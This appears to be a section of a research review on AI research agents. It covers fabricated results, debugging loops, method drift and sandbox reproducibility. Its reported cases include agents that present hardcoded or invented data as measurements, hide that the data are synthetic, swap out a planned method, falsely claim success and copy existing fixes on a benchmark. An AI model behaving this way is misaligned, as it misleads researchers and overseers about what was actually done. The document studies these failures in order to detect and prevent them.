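Six AI researchers checked FabScore's accuracy on 30 of the papers. Two of them examined each reported fabrication and agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%, and agreed with FabScore about the type of fabrication in 119 of those 142. In most of the other 23, FabScore had labelled a claim as a result fabrication and the researchers considered it an experiment fabrication, so the 16.8% figure for experiment fabrications may be slightly too low.

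The researchers checked only the cases that FabScore had flagged, so its recall (the share of all fabrications that it finds) is unknown. Another result from the same 30 papers suggests that it misses many. The figures above come from running FabScore on Anthropic's Claude Code. When Hui Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex instead, FabScore reported 337 fabrications and they confirmed 270, nearly twice as many as with Claude Code. The two agents may have divided the results into claims differently, but if their lists were similar, Claude Code found at most about half of the fabrications in these papers. Hui Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because it raised fewer false alarms, so 21.2% is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate.

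### What takes the place of the experiment

Hui Chen and colleagues then had a language model sort the 1,479 fabricated claims by cause. They report the results separately for each type of fabrication, and the table below converts them into shares of all fabricated claims. A hardcoded value is a number written directly into the program instead of calculated by it, and mock data are invented data used in place of real data.

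| Cause | Share of fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Hardcoded or simulated values replace part of the experiment | 35% |
| A formula or measure gives incorrect values | 19% |
| The program's logic or order of steps differs from the paper | 15% |
| The reported number conflicts with saved logs or files | 12% |
| Mock data replace the real data | 4% |
| A bug makes the code run incorrectly | 3% |
| Other causes | 12% |

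Invented values and data account for about 40% of the fabricated claims, and wrong formulas, different logic and bugs account for about 37%. These shares are less certain than the verdicts that the claims were fabricated, because Hui Chen and colleagues report no human check of how the claims were sorted by type.

A paper submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI systems as the main authors, presented numbers generated from a hardcoded value as measurements. It reported that a method called BiCA had a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5 points, and defined this rate as the share of attempts in which the task reached its goal within a limited number of steps. The evaluation script started with a success rate of 0.85 and used a random-number generator to produce values around it, instead of making many attempts and counting the successes. The 4.5 points therefore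 reflect only the random numbers, not variation between real attempts.

Anyone who reran this code would get a figure close to 85%, and probably exactly the same figure if they used the same seed. The paper could therefore pass a simple reproducibility test even though nobody had measured the success rate. Anyone who read the script could see the problem, but AI reviewers missed over 85% of the fabrications that FabScore found in the conference papers.

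Another Agents4Science submission claimed a 15–30% improvement over existing methods on real datasets. Its repository contained no such comparison. The code had a hard-coded list of scores and a comment describing the creation of synthetic data "for demonstration". The agent may have written a placeholder and later treated its output as a finding, but the files don't show how the 15–30% figure reached the paper.

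Hui Chen and colleagues suggest that agents take such shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement or when they can't find the data. That is plausible, but FabScore examines only the finished paper and its files, so it can detect a substitution without identifying the cause. It also compares the code with the final paper, not the original plan, so it will not flag an agent that simplifies its method and then describes the simpler version accurately.

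### Why some systems have far lower rates

The 144 papers came from four sources. Three are automated systems: the AI Scientist, MLR-Agent (a 2025 system for open-ended machine-learning research) and FARS, which Tang, Sun and colleagues describe in *FARS* (2026). The fourth is Agents4Science, where people helped the AI authors. The fifth column of the table leaves out claims that FabScore could neither verify nor refute.

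| Source | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Fabricated, as a share of settled claims | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (30 papers) | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 14% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (30) | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 55% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (27) | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 37% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (27) | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 64% | 81.5% |
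| FARS (30) | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The fabrication rate runs from 0.4% for FARS to 53.6% for the rejected conference papers. Part of this range reflects how much usable code each source provided, because a paper can lower its measured rate by omitting code. The accepted conference papers have a slightly lower measured rate than the AI Scientist, 11.7% against 13.9%, but FabScore could settle less than a third of their claims, and more than a third of the settled claims were fabricated.

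Newer models don't explain the whole pattern either, since the AI Scientist used 2024 models such as GPT-4o and still had a much lower rate than MLR-Agent, which used 2025 models. One likely reason is that the AI Scientist edits an existing program and works with fixed datasets, while MLR-Agent has to build everything itself. FabScore found no data fabrication in the AI Scientist's papers, whereas MLR-Agent's papers contain roughly three-quarters of the cases in the study. Supplying the data probably removes one common reason to invent them. But starting from an existing program also restricts the agent to easier and more familiar experiments, which may account for some of the advantage.

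Human involvement did not prevent fabrication at Agents4Science, where 38 of the 54 papers contained at least one instance. This doesn't show that human involvement made fabrication more common, because the conference papers covered different topics from the automated systems' papers, and Hui Chen and colleagues did not know which models the authors used.

FARS has several features that could explain its low rate. A planning agent turns each proposal into an ordered list of experiments in a fixed format, and the harness hands them over one at a time. Before each experiment, a separate agent compares the detailed plan with the proposal. Afterward, the harness checks that the outputs are complete, and the writing agent traces the paper's numbers back to saved files. FARS also avoids many obstacles by storing common models and datasets locally and excluding ideas that need human annotators or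 more computing than its budget allows. If an idea fails, the system can publish the negative result, so it doesn't need a success to finish a paper.

Nobody has tested these features separately, and FARS also had newer models than the other two automated systems. The comparison therefore shows that a low rate is possible, but not which part of the design achieves it. Giving the same model the same tasks with and without a plan review, for instance, would be much more informative.

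Even for FARS, matching numbers don't guarantee sound research. Tang and colleagues had volunteer researchers review 140 of the system's papers, with access to the code and logs. The reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 papers (27.9%), whereas FabScore flagged three out of 30. These figures are compatible because the reviewers also looked for invented citations, false claims of novelty and badly designed experiments. Their overall ratings averaged 3.2 out of 10, below the acceptance threshold of 6.

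### When the data cannot support the result

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tests what agents do when they meet an obstacle, using 33 research tasks designed so that an agent could not complete them honestly. In some, the data were missing, while others required the agent to use an online service without the necessary password or write a laboratory procedure from incomplete notes. The correct response was to stop and explain the problem. Seven language models attempted each task once in a simple harness that let them run code, write files and quit with an explanation.

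Human annotators found clear misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs, or 15.6%. The figure rises to 34.2% with the inclusion of reports that were methodologically unsound or incomplete but not misconduct. Misconduct ranged from one of 33 tasks for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 12 of 33 for Kimi 2.5 Pro. No model misused test data or reported only favourable measures in the tasks designed to tempt them to. The models did worst when they lacked data, procedural details or a tool that the task required.

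The clearest results come from three tasks with missing data, which Yang and colleagues ran three times per model. One task asked for an analysis of sensor readings from industrial machines, but the file supplied contained only nine column headings. In one run, Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It named four machines that did not exist, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule, without disclosing that it had invented the data.

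Across the three tasks, the models produced synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs (57%) and concealed this in 13 (21%). The detailed results show that six of the seven models invented data in every run of the sensor task and of an oceanography task with missing measurements. GPT-5.2 never did so in these repeated runs, although Yang and colleagues write that all seven models generated synthetic data. No model invented data in the remaining task, which provided a week of real electricity readings, enough for a limited analysis.

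The instructions may have encouraged this behaviour, because they told the agent never to stop for errors, missing data or uncertainty. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the three tasks without that pressure.

| Instructions | Runs with synthetic data | Runs that concealed it |
|---|---|---|
| With pressure to finish | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 13 of 63 (20.6%) |
| Without pressure to finish | 35 of 63 (55.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

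Removing the pressure made the models much more likely to disclose the synthetic data but hardly changed how often they produced it. The difficulty of the work may not explain why agents invent results in such cases, since programming skill can't recover readings from an empty file. A more capable model would face the same choice between stopping and inventing something. Disclosure helps the reader but doesn't repair the analysis. Yang and colleagues found that agents often mentioned a limitation in one section and left the main findings and recommendations unchanged.

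These percentages don't measure how often agents invent data in ordinary research, where most tasks are possible. They come from three tasks and from models older than the current generation. The researchers did the annotation themselves and did not measure how closely their judgements agreed. Still, six models made the same choice in all three runs of two tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

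GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that language models can respond to missing data without making it up. Yang and colleagues recommend training models to treat an honest stop as a valid outcome, and adding checks that halt an analysis when evidence is missing. For the empty sensor file, a check that counts the rows would be enough.

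## What self-debugging repairs and what it hides

Unlike the empty sensor file, most obstacles in a research run are ordinary program errors, and agents fix many of them without help. They run the code, read the error message, change the code and run it again. This helps explain why agents now finish most of the experiments they start. But a program can also stop producing errors because it no longer carries out the planned experiment, and a debugging loop that checks only for errors will not catch this.

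### How the debugging loop works

In its simplest form, the loop has five steps:

1. The agent writes a program from the plan.
2. The harness runs the program and records its logs, its scores and whether it crashed.
3. If the program crashed, the agent looks for the cause in the logs and changes the code.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a run succeeds or the agent has used up its attempts.
5. The harness keeps a program that ran and abandons one that never did.

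*EvoScientist* (2026) sets a separate limit on attempts for each of four stages: getting a first version to run, tuning its settings, testing the proposed method and running ablations.

In the first AI Scientist, every change built on the version immediately before it, so a bad change stayed in the code. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) replaced this sequence with a tree of versions. If a version crashes, the system labels it "buggy" and stores the error message. If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and the system also labels the version "buggy" if a legend is missing or a chart is misleading. The system then picks several versions to develop in parallel. With a preset probability it picks a buggy one to repair, and otherwise it picks a promising working one to improve. If a change fails, the earlier working version is still in the tree. Other tree-search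 agents differ mainly in how they choose the next version. According to *FML-bench* (2026), the agent AIDE alternates between improving its best version and repairing a randomly chosen broken one.

Tang and colleagues' AI-Researcher adds a second agent, an "advisor", that checks whether the code implements the intended ideas. The coding agent first trains a prototype on a small part of the data or for only one or two passes. The advisor then reviews the code and recommends changes. Successful prototypes go on to full-scale experiments, and the system labels those that keep failing as unfeasible.

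### More runs finish

In an early independent test, reported in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the first AI Scientist a short working program that recommends films and asked it to find ways of saving energy. GPT-4o wrote the changes and could edit each program up to five times, but five of the 12 experiments never ran. The system often cycled through faulty versions of the same code.

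Later systems finish their tasks far more often. AI-Researcher produced running code for 93.8% of its tasks with Claude models, and Yu and colleagues report "robust execution" in 93% of their 30 reproductions. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison with the 58% in the earlier test. For example, Yu and colleagues' agent could start from code that the original researchers had published.

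Much of the gain comes from better models. Tang and colleagues ran the same harness with two model families on a subset of tasks, and Claude finished 87.5% of the tasks while GPT-4o models finished 50%. The GPT-4o models often could not fix mismatched array sizes or unstable training, even after several attempts. The debugging loop's contribution is harder to isolate. Yu and colleagues scored GPT-4o without a loop near zero out of 100 for reliability and Claude Code at 62, but the two systems differ in model as well as loop.

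Better diagnosis may also help. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SAGE, a system that considers several possible causes of a failure before trying a repair. An LLM judge gave its work on 12 topics an average score of 52.0, compared with 24.8 for AutoResearchClaw, the system it extends, and 48.2 for AI Scientist-v2. A topic without a finished paper scored zero, so some of the difference probably comes from how many papers each system completed.

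### A run without errors can still be wrong

One of the experiments that did run in Beel and colleagues' test tried to save energy by adjusting the number of parts used in cross-validation, which tests a model by splitting the data into parts and holding out a different part each time. The program should have tried two, three, four and five parts, but it always used two. It also failed to re-run the standard method for comparison. This made the new method look more accurate, which Beel and colleagues consider impossible by design. The system changed the program once, then left it unchanged for the four remaining rounds. Since nothing had crashed, there was no error message pointing to the mistakes.

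Many harnesses define success this narrowly. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) labels code "non-buggy" as soon as it produces a results file. AI Scientist-v2 also checks the plots, but this did not catch a serious problem in its best-known paper, which scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold. Yamada and colleagues examined the code by hand and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. A model can score well on such a test by memorizing training examples.

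Tang and colleagues measured both whether AI-Researcher's code ran and whether it was correct, so their results show the gap between the two most directly. Although 93.8% of the programs ran, LLM judges gave them an average of 2.65 for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5. That is below the scale's midpoint of 3, though Tang and colleagues describe it as above the median threshold. When the system implemented its own ideas, every program ran, but the average correctness score was 2.25. In one task, a GPT-4o model reported building a Diffusion Transformer, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, but the code contained an ordinary image-recognition network and no diffusion component.

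Better models have not removed the problem. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) find in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that an automated reviewer rates the AI Scientist's papers higher with each generation of models, but that incorrect implementation of the main idea is still a common failure. In *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, an AI Scientist-v2 submission claimed to use two standard particle-physics simulators, but its code fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself.

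Allowing more attempts gets more programs to run, but it doesn't make a running program more likely to be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that each change to a broken program has a 10% chance of repairing the fault, a 10% chance of removing the error by dropping part of the experiment, and an 80% chance of leaving the program broken. With up to five attempts, 67% of the programs end up running, and half of those are wrong. With up to 20 attempts, 99% run, and half of those are still wrong.

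### Removing the error but not its cause

Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of repair using the example of a program that runs out of GPU memory while training on images of 256 by 256 pixels. The agent could shrink the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes the error but changes the experiment. Or it could process half as many images at a time and combine the results of two batches before each update to the model, which also removes the error and keeps the training essentially the same, though slower. A harness that checks only for crashes would accept either repair.

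Agents often cut the amount of data or training. Yu and colleagues had an agent try to reproduce the results of PEGASUS, a model that writes summaries. When the pretrained model failed to download, the agent trained one from scratch with three passes through 50,000 examples. This model scored 32% below one older model and 55% below another, although the original paper had reported that PEGASUS outperformed both. The agent's model was barely trained, so the experiment did not test the original paper's claim.

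A fallback is harder to spot. Programmers can write an exception handler, a piece of code that runs when another step fails. If the handler stops the program and reports the problem, it is harmless. If it supplies a substitute, the program carries on and the log may show nothing unusual. In another of the reproductions, a program had to answer questions with the help of documents it retrieved. When retrieval failed, the program answered from the language model's memory and got 1.8% of the answers right, compared with 42.1% when retrieval worked. Averaging the two would give a number that describes neither method. (Yu and colleagues' summary table instead gives the string-matching account of this run mentioned earlier.)

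The agent can also replace the method itself with a simpler one. This may happen in several small steps, each of which looks like a reasonable repair.

### A slow training run treated as a bug

Trehan and Chopra call this gradual replacement "implementation drift" in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Their clearest example involved a world model, a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. A planner can use these predictions to search a tree of possible futures. The idea was to train the two together in environments with some randomness, so that the world model would become most accurate where the planner needed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiment, and Claude Code wrote and ran the program.

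The first problems were real bugs. The agent had made a mathematical error in the step that updates the world model, and the planner could handle only one situation at a time, while the training program sent it many. Combining the planner with the training program multiplied the workload, and the program completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour. At that speed, the full run would have taken more than 100 hours, but the plan allowed six hours on one GPU. The cloud service's time limits then cut the training off.

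The agent treated the slow run as a fault in the method, although it could have rewritten the planner to handle many situations at once or reported that the experiment did not fit the budget. It rewrote the training program around an actor-critic, a standard technique in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The new version ran much faster but no longer included the tree search that defined the idea. In its notes, the agent wrote that this version preserved the project's core idea of training everything jointly.

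A separate evaluation agent noticed the change and called the method's name a misnomer, but also called the rewrite "pragmatic and technically sound". The study would still have been weak if the program had implemented the method faithfully, because the agent used only one seed and the test environment was so easy that both the new method and the baseline avoided almost every catastrophe.

This was one of four attempts to produce a paper:

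| Idea | Outcome | What happened to the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Help agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners | Failed while running | The agent wrote simplified skeletons and kept returning to an outdated library |
| Train a world model and a planner together | Failed at evaluation | An actor-critic replaced the tree search |
| Train a world model to reproduce what a vision-language model perceives | Failed at evaluation | The rebuilt baseline received rewards of zero, and one line of code kept the new training signal from reaching the part it should have trained |
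| Detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from inconsistent answers | Accepted at Agents4Science 2025 | The detector failed, and the agent changed the study into an investigation of why |

The rewards of zero help explain the very weak baseline mentioned earlier. The one successful study was mostly data analysis and did not require the agent to build a complicated model, which is partly why Trehan and Chopra had chosen it. This fits the view that drift becomes more likely as the method becomes harder to implement, but four ideas are too few to establish that, and the models date from 2025.

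### Thirty reproductions with few crashes

Yu and colleagues provide a larger sample of 30 reproductions. Their harness, ABE-Ralph, treats its list of requirements as binding and checks the result against it. About 28 of the 30 runs (93%) achieved robust execution, including at least 15 of the 17 flawed runs. The table groups the flaws into five kinds, and a run can appear in more than one row.

| Kind of failure | Runs | Example |
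|---|---|---|
| Core method or comparison missing | 5 | A study of a faster way to generate images never ran the slower method it was meant to beat |
| Set-up changed without authorisation | 6 | All nine runs on simulated robots crashed, and the report claimed success based on a simpler pole-balancing task |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | An image-recognition model did worse than older networks because the agent skipped its large-scale pretraining |
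| Results saved under the wrong name | 2 | The program wrote "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |
| Unfinished experiments | 16 | The study of image generation completed four of its 12 planned conditions |

A missing comparison is more serious than a wrong label because it leaves the main claim untested, whereas the label is a formatting problem that takes a minute to fix. Since 16 studies were unfinished, "robust execution" can't mean that every planned experiment ran.

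Some of the failures may have been unavoidable. The contract for one task allows a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory and at most 18 hours of computing, which is too little to repeat the pretraining that some of these models depend on. An agent can still report that the budget was too small to test the claim, and it fails if it instead presents the small experiment as a test of the original conclusion.

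### Keeping the method intact during repairs

Most proposed remedies give the harness something to check besides whether the program crashed. There is little evidence for each remedy individually, because researchers usually add several at once.

**Tests written from the specification.** For the cross-validation study, a test could check that the program uses all four planned numbers of parts. For the world model, it could check that the planner's errors change the world model's weights. It is best to write such tests before the code, since an agent that writes them afterwards may test only what its code already does. After their early failures, Trehan and Chopra told the agent to verify and test its code before running the experiment, but they did not compare results with and without this step. Chen's (2025) *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* has the harness check the acceptance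 criteria before the run and the resulting files afterwards. This can stop an agent from marking a failed run as complete, but it catches a changed method only if the criteria mention it.

ABE-Ralph's contract can list essential parts of a method that the agent may not remove, such as a particular network layer. A program searches the finished code for these parts and fails the run if one is missing. When Yu and colleagues removed these checks, the average overall score fell only from 44.2 to 42.6. This small drop is hard to interpret because they also removed the instruction to look for reference code.

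Another comparison suggests that enforcing the requirements matters more than stating them. Claude Code received the same requirements as written instructions and scored 78 out of 100 for following the original method, while ABE-Ralph scored 90, though the two systems also differ in other ways. A search for components also doesn't show whether they have any effect. Trehan and Chopra's third study would probably have passed such a search, because the new training signal was in the code even though it did nothing.

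Trehan and Chopra had Claude Code end each session by recording what it did, which files it changed, and what technical decisions it made and why. It could not edit earlier entries. If an entry gives "too slow" as the reason for a new training method, a reviewer can see which change to check. However, the agent writes this record itself, and Trehan and Chopra found that evaluators who relied on the agent's reports instead of the raw logs overlooked obvious failures. The harness in *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* therefore keeps its own log of every action.

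The same harness uses a verifier that starts without the working agent's conversation and can run on a different model. Its input therefore leaves out the series of small compromises that made the final version seem reasonable. The strongest evidence for review comes from ABE-Ralph, where a language model in the role of a senior reviewer compares the report with the original paper's claims. One test removed both this reviewer and the instructions to look for the root causes of problems. The average score fell by 5.5 points and the results varied much more, but the loss of the reviewer may not account for all of the change.

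AI-Researcher's low correctness scores show that having a second agent review the work does not guarantee correct results. The reviewer also needs the power to block a result, because agents often report conclusions despite flaws they have already found. ABE-Ralph fails a run that is missing a component, even if the reviewer approves it.

The harness could have a rule that time limits are not errors. After a timeout or a memory failure, the agent would be allowed to change how the program runs, for example by using smaller batches, but not what it computes. If the program still couldn't finish, the harness would record the experiment as incomplete. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) applies the same distinction to scoring. It counts runs that end because of a technical failure separately from wrong scientific answers, and treats only the wrong answers as evidence about the agent's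 reasoning. When experiments finish much faster than planned, AI Scientist-v2 suggests making them more complex. The same signal could reveal that an agent has cut an experiment short.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of this rule by itself. ABE-Ralph includes a version of it, yet six of its runs still changed the set-up and 16 left experiments unfinished. Reporting an experiment as incomplete is better than reporting a false result, but finishing it takes faster code or more computing time.

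## Sandboxes and the computing environment

An agent's sandbox controls computing time, library versions, files, network access and hardware, any of which can change a result even when the code stays the same.

### What a sandbox fixes and what it records

Most sandboxes are containers, closed-off areas of a computer with their own files and programs. A container starts from an image, a saved copy of those files, so every run can begin in the same state.

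| Part of the environment | What the sandbox can fix | What to save for a re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Operating system files, compilers and basic tools | The image, or a code that identifies its exact version |
| Libraries | One exact ("pinned") version of each package | A lock file that lists every installed version |
| File system | Which folders the agent can read or change | The code, data and outputs, with the agent's changes |
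| Network | Which websites and services the agent can reach | Copies of whatever the agent downloaded |
| Limits | Running time, memory and GPU use | The limits, and whether the run hit them |
| Hardware | The type and number of processors and GPUs | The same details, plus the GPU driver version |

A container relies on the host machine's GPU driver and kernel (the core of the operating system), so the same container image can work on one computer and fail on another.

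A sandbox may not enforce the settings recorded for it. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, lists an 8 GB memory limit for every container but discloses that the containers could exceed it. Anyone who repeated the experiment with an enforced 8 GB limit might see crashes that never happened in the original.

### One run from clean image to saved files

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave agents 100 machine-learning papers to reproduce and described their sandbox in enough detail to follow a run through it:

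1. The harness starts a container from a read-only image. The image contains Python 3.12, compilers and Nvidia's GPU software, but not PyTorch, the library that most machine-learning code needs.
2. The harness attaches the folders that the agent may use. The agent can write to a workspace and an evidence folder, and can read but not change a reference copy of the paper.
3. The agent downloads any code that the original researchers released and installs the libraries it needs.
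4. The agent runs its GPU jobs through a single tool. The tool charges the time to a fixed budget and refuses any request that could exceed what is left.
5. The harness logs each command and saves the output of every GPU job in a numbered file. The evidence folder also holds a lock file and the changes to the code.
6. The agent writes a report, which must include one command that reproduces the measured number from a clean state. The harness then deletes the installed libraries and any oversized files, and keeps the rest.

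To repeat this run, a second person needs the image, the lock file, the changed code and the final command. They also need the seeds, the system settings that the program reads, and any datasets or model weights that were too large to keep. Because the harness deleted the libraries, the second person has to reinstall them from the lock file, which works only while the package servers still offer those versions.

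The hardware also caused some build failures. The GPU machines in this study had ARM processors, which can't run packages compiled for the more common Intel and AMD chips. One of the four models had eight build failures on papers with complete releases, five of them caused by packages with no ready-made ARM version.

### Isolation and capture

A sandbox has two jobs, and it can do one well but fail at the other. The first is isolation, which means keeping answers, test data and the files of other runs away from the agent. The second is capture, which means saving enough information for someone to repeat the run.

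Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, found that agents were not fully isolated from existing solutions in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which they fix problems in real software. In 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs, the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. After Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

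Records from the original runs revealed the copying, but not how well the model would have done without it. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87.1 points, but the score dropped by only 14 points without them, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks by itself.

Limiting a container's computing resources does not isolate it from the internet. *ProjDevBench* (2026) caps each container at 8 GB of memory and four processor cores but allows full internet access. *SkillsBench* (2026) deletes each container after a trial so that nothing carries over to the next one. This isolates trials well, but it also destroys any file that the harness has not copied out first.

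Records of an agent's run can be altered or incomplete. In the RECLAIM sandbox, the harness logged the agent's commands in a folder that the agent could change, so the agent could rewrite the log. Salunkhe and colleagues disclose that they had no check for such edits, and told their LLM judge to treat all the saved files as unverified. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) avoids the problem by collecting evidence through channels that the agent can't alter, including snapshots of the environment before and after each run. Even a protected log can be incomplete. Ding and colleagues note that it doesn't record a manual edit, or a tool call made outside the harness.

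Some sandboxes both restrict an agent's network access and record its traffic. For one set of runs, *Hearsay* (2026) placed the agent in a network whose only exit was a logging proxy, a program that passes on requests and records them. The model provider had stored its own copies of the 708 model calls, so the researchers could compare the two records byte by byte.

Incidents in 2026 showed that supposedly closed test environments were connected to the internet, so isolation must be tested. Before a run, for example, the harness can try to open an outside website, read the held-out data and find another run's files, and confirm that all three attempts fail.

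### Four ways the environment changed a score

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) re-ran the code behind papers from five AI research systems, and some scores changed because the computing environment had changed. The tasks were optimisation problems from computer systems research, each with an official evaluator. The team had built one of the systems and adapted the other four to these tasks, so the adaptation may have caused some of the failures.

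The clearest case involved an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads from the system it runs on. AI Scientist-v2 wrote a program that decides how to distribute language models across GPUs. The program looped through different settings and kept the best, but only if a certain variable was not set. The variable was unset during the original search, and the program scored 26.26. The official re-run set it, so the program used its default settings and scored 22.34, or 15% less. The same thing happened in one other paper by AI Scientist-v2.

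The 26.26 was a real measurement, and a saved list of environment variables would have explained the difference. The variable probably came from the adaptation, because Meng and colleagues had added guarded evaluation code to the system's starting program. The higher score may not deserve credit anyway, because the code in all three of the system's papers on this task called the official evaluator to choose its settings, which the audit counts as a specification violation.

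Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs imported helper files that existed only in the folder where the system had developed them. The task required a single file, but the system plans its programs as several files before it takes that rule into account. These five submissions crashed when the auditors ran them without the helper files, and the evaluator returned a fallback score. Running each submission once in an empty container before writing the paper would have exposed the missing files.

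AutoResearchClaw used its own copy of an evaluator for a task about the cost of sending data between cloud services. The copy contained a change that was not in the official version, so the two gave the same program different scores. Comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, would have shown that the evaluators differed.

The fourth case can arise without anyone making a mistake. One task was to write a program that spreads the parts of a large model evenly across GPUs. The score combined how even the result was with how long the program took to run, so the same program scores better on a faster machine. Meng and colleagues excluded this task when they checked whether reported scores could be reproduced.

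Researchers can make timed scores more dependable by controlling the machine. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran its tests on a dedicated machine. It averaged three measurements of each reference time before any agent started, then used those averages for all 1,755 trials. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) reserved separate processor cores for the operating system and the container software so that background work could not slow the program under test. These steps make times comparable on one machine, but anyone using different hardware has to remeasure the baseline.

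Problems with the computing environment also left all 30 papers from AutoResearchClaw and AI Scientist-v2 without figures. AutoResearchClaw's figure-drawing agent needed a container image that the auditors did not have, and AI Scientist-v2 looked for its results in a folder that the adapted version did not use. The missing figures may have lowered the papers' review scores for reasons unrelated to the research.

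### How limits shape results

A time limit affects which experiments an agent can run. If one training run takes two hours and the study compares a new method with a baseline, the agent can train each six times with different seeds in 24 hours. In four hours it can train each only once, and a small difference between the two runs may be due to chance. Shorter training would allow more runs but would change the experiment, as it did in the PEGASUS reproduction.

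NatureBench, which asks agents to match results from Nature-family papers, allows four hours for every task. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, NatureBench attributes 24.4% of its failed runs to insufficient budget or time. In their own study, they sized each GPU budget to the experiment, and failed attempts used an average of only 29% of it, so more time alone would not have helped most of those agents.

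Memory limits can cause failures that look like the agent's fault. *AgentCgroup* (2026) replayed the memory use of three coding-agent sessions that together needed about 1,233 MB, on a system with 1,100 MB available. The operating system killed one session. When the researchers slowed the two low-priority sessions instead of letting them compete for memory, all three finished. A reader could not tell the killed session from one that failed because of a bug in the agent's code if the log recorded only "process ended".

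These effects are large enough to change a ranking. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-percentage-point gap in scores between the settings with the most and least resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The top models on such benchmarks often differ by less.

The agent also needs information about its computing limits to plan its work. *AOS-Bench* states the number of processor cores and the amount of memory in the agent's instructions. Anyone who changes the container's limits has to update the instructions too, or the agent will plan its work around the old limits.

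### Building the environment from a raw repository

Many benchmarks give the agent a container in which the software already works. CORE-Bench, for example, includes only papers with code that its creators could run. High scores on such benchmarks don't show whether an agent could set up the same code on a new machine, where published code often fails. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which only 25% of the R programs in a research archive ran on the first attempt. In another study, over 90% of published notebooks (documents that combine code and text) did not list the outside software they needed.

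*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 44 machine-learning repositories. Each agent started with GPU drivers but no machine-learning libraries and had to set up the environment without changing the original code. For each check, the table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the agents, counting only the repositories that support that check.

| Check | Success rate |
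|---|---|
| The installed libraries can detect the GPU | 79.5–93.2% |
| The main program runs without a GPU | 51.7–58.6% |
| The main program runs on one GPU | 41.9–48.8% |
| The main program runs on several GPUs | 34.4–37.5% |

Detecting a GPU is a poor test of whether research code will run. One repository needed a package called mmcv, which appeared to be installed because a simple import worked. Training failed because it also needed a component compiled for the exact versions of the other libraries. Two agents each spent more than ten minutes and installed over 11 GB of software, but both failed on this component.

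Three of the four agents also each made between 16 and 20 false claims about their finished environments, mostly that something worked when it did not. Codex made only four, partly because it left a field empty when unsure, so its low count does not mean that its environments worked better.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that uses the code from 51 papers published between 2008 and 2025. The agent received a new virtual machine without GPU drivers and had 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task, to set up the code. A hidden test then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 51.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 47.1% and GPT-5.4-Mini 7.8%. The researchers' own set-up scripts passed all 51, so every task was possible.

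In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own before reaching a limit, and in 60 of those it reported success. Often it had tested the wrong thing. When GPT-5.3-Codex set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently, it tried AdaLoRA's own library on a toy model and declared the task complete. The paper's experiment then failed immediately because another library was missing. A general check for crashes and missing packages would have missed 99 of the 181 failures. Only the hidden test caught those, by checking for the outputs that the experiment should produce.

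An agent may have to change old code to get it to run. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility file and edited eight other files to run a data-storage system from 2011. Anyone trying to reproduce the result needs those changes as well as the original code, and has to check that the changes didn't alter the experiment.

Both benchmarks used models older than the current generation. In the more recent RECLAIM study, build and dependency problems were the main cause of failure in only 24 of 400 runs. The tasks and models differ too much across these studies to measure a trend, but set-up was not the main obstacle in RECLAIM.

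A working environment may be impossible to rebuild if the agent reached it through dozens of undocumented repairs. ResearchEnvBench and DeployBench both test the machine that the agent leaves behind, so they don't check whether the environment can be rebuilt. *EnvAgent* (2026) includes a benchmark that does, by building a new container from the agent's Dockerfile (the instructions for building its image) and running its checks inside.

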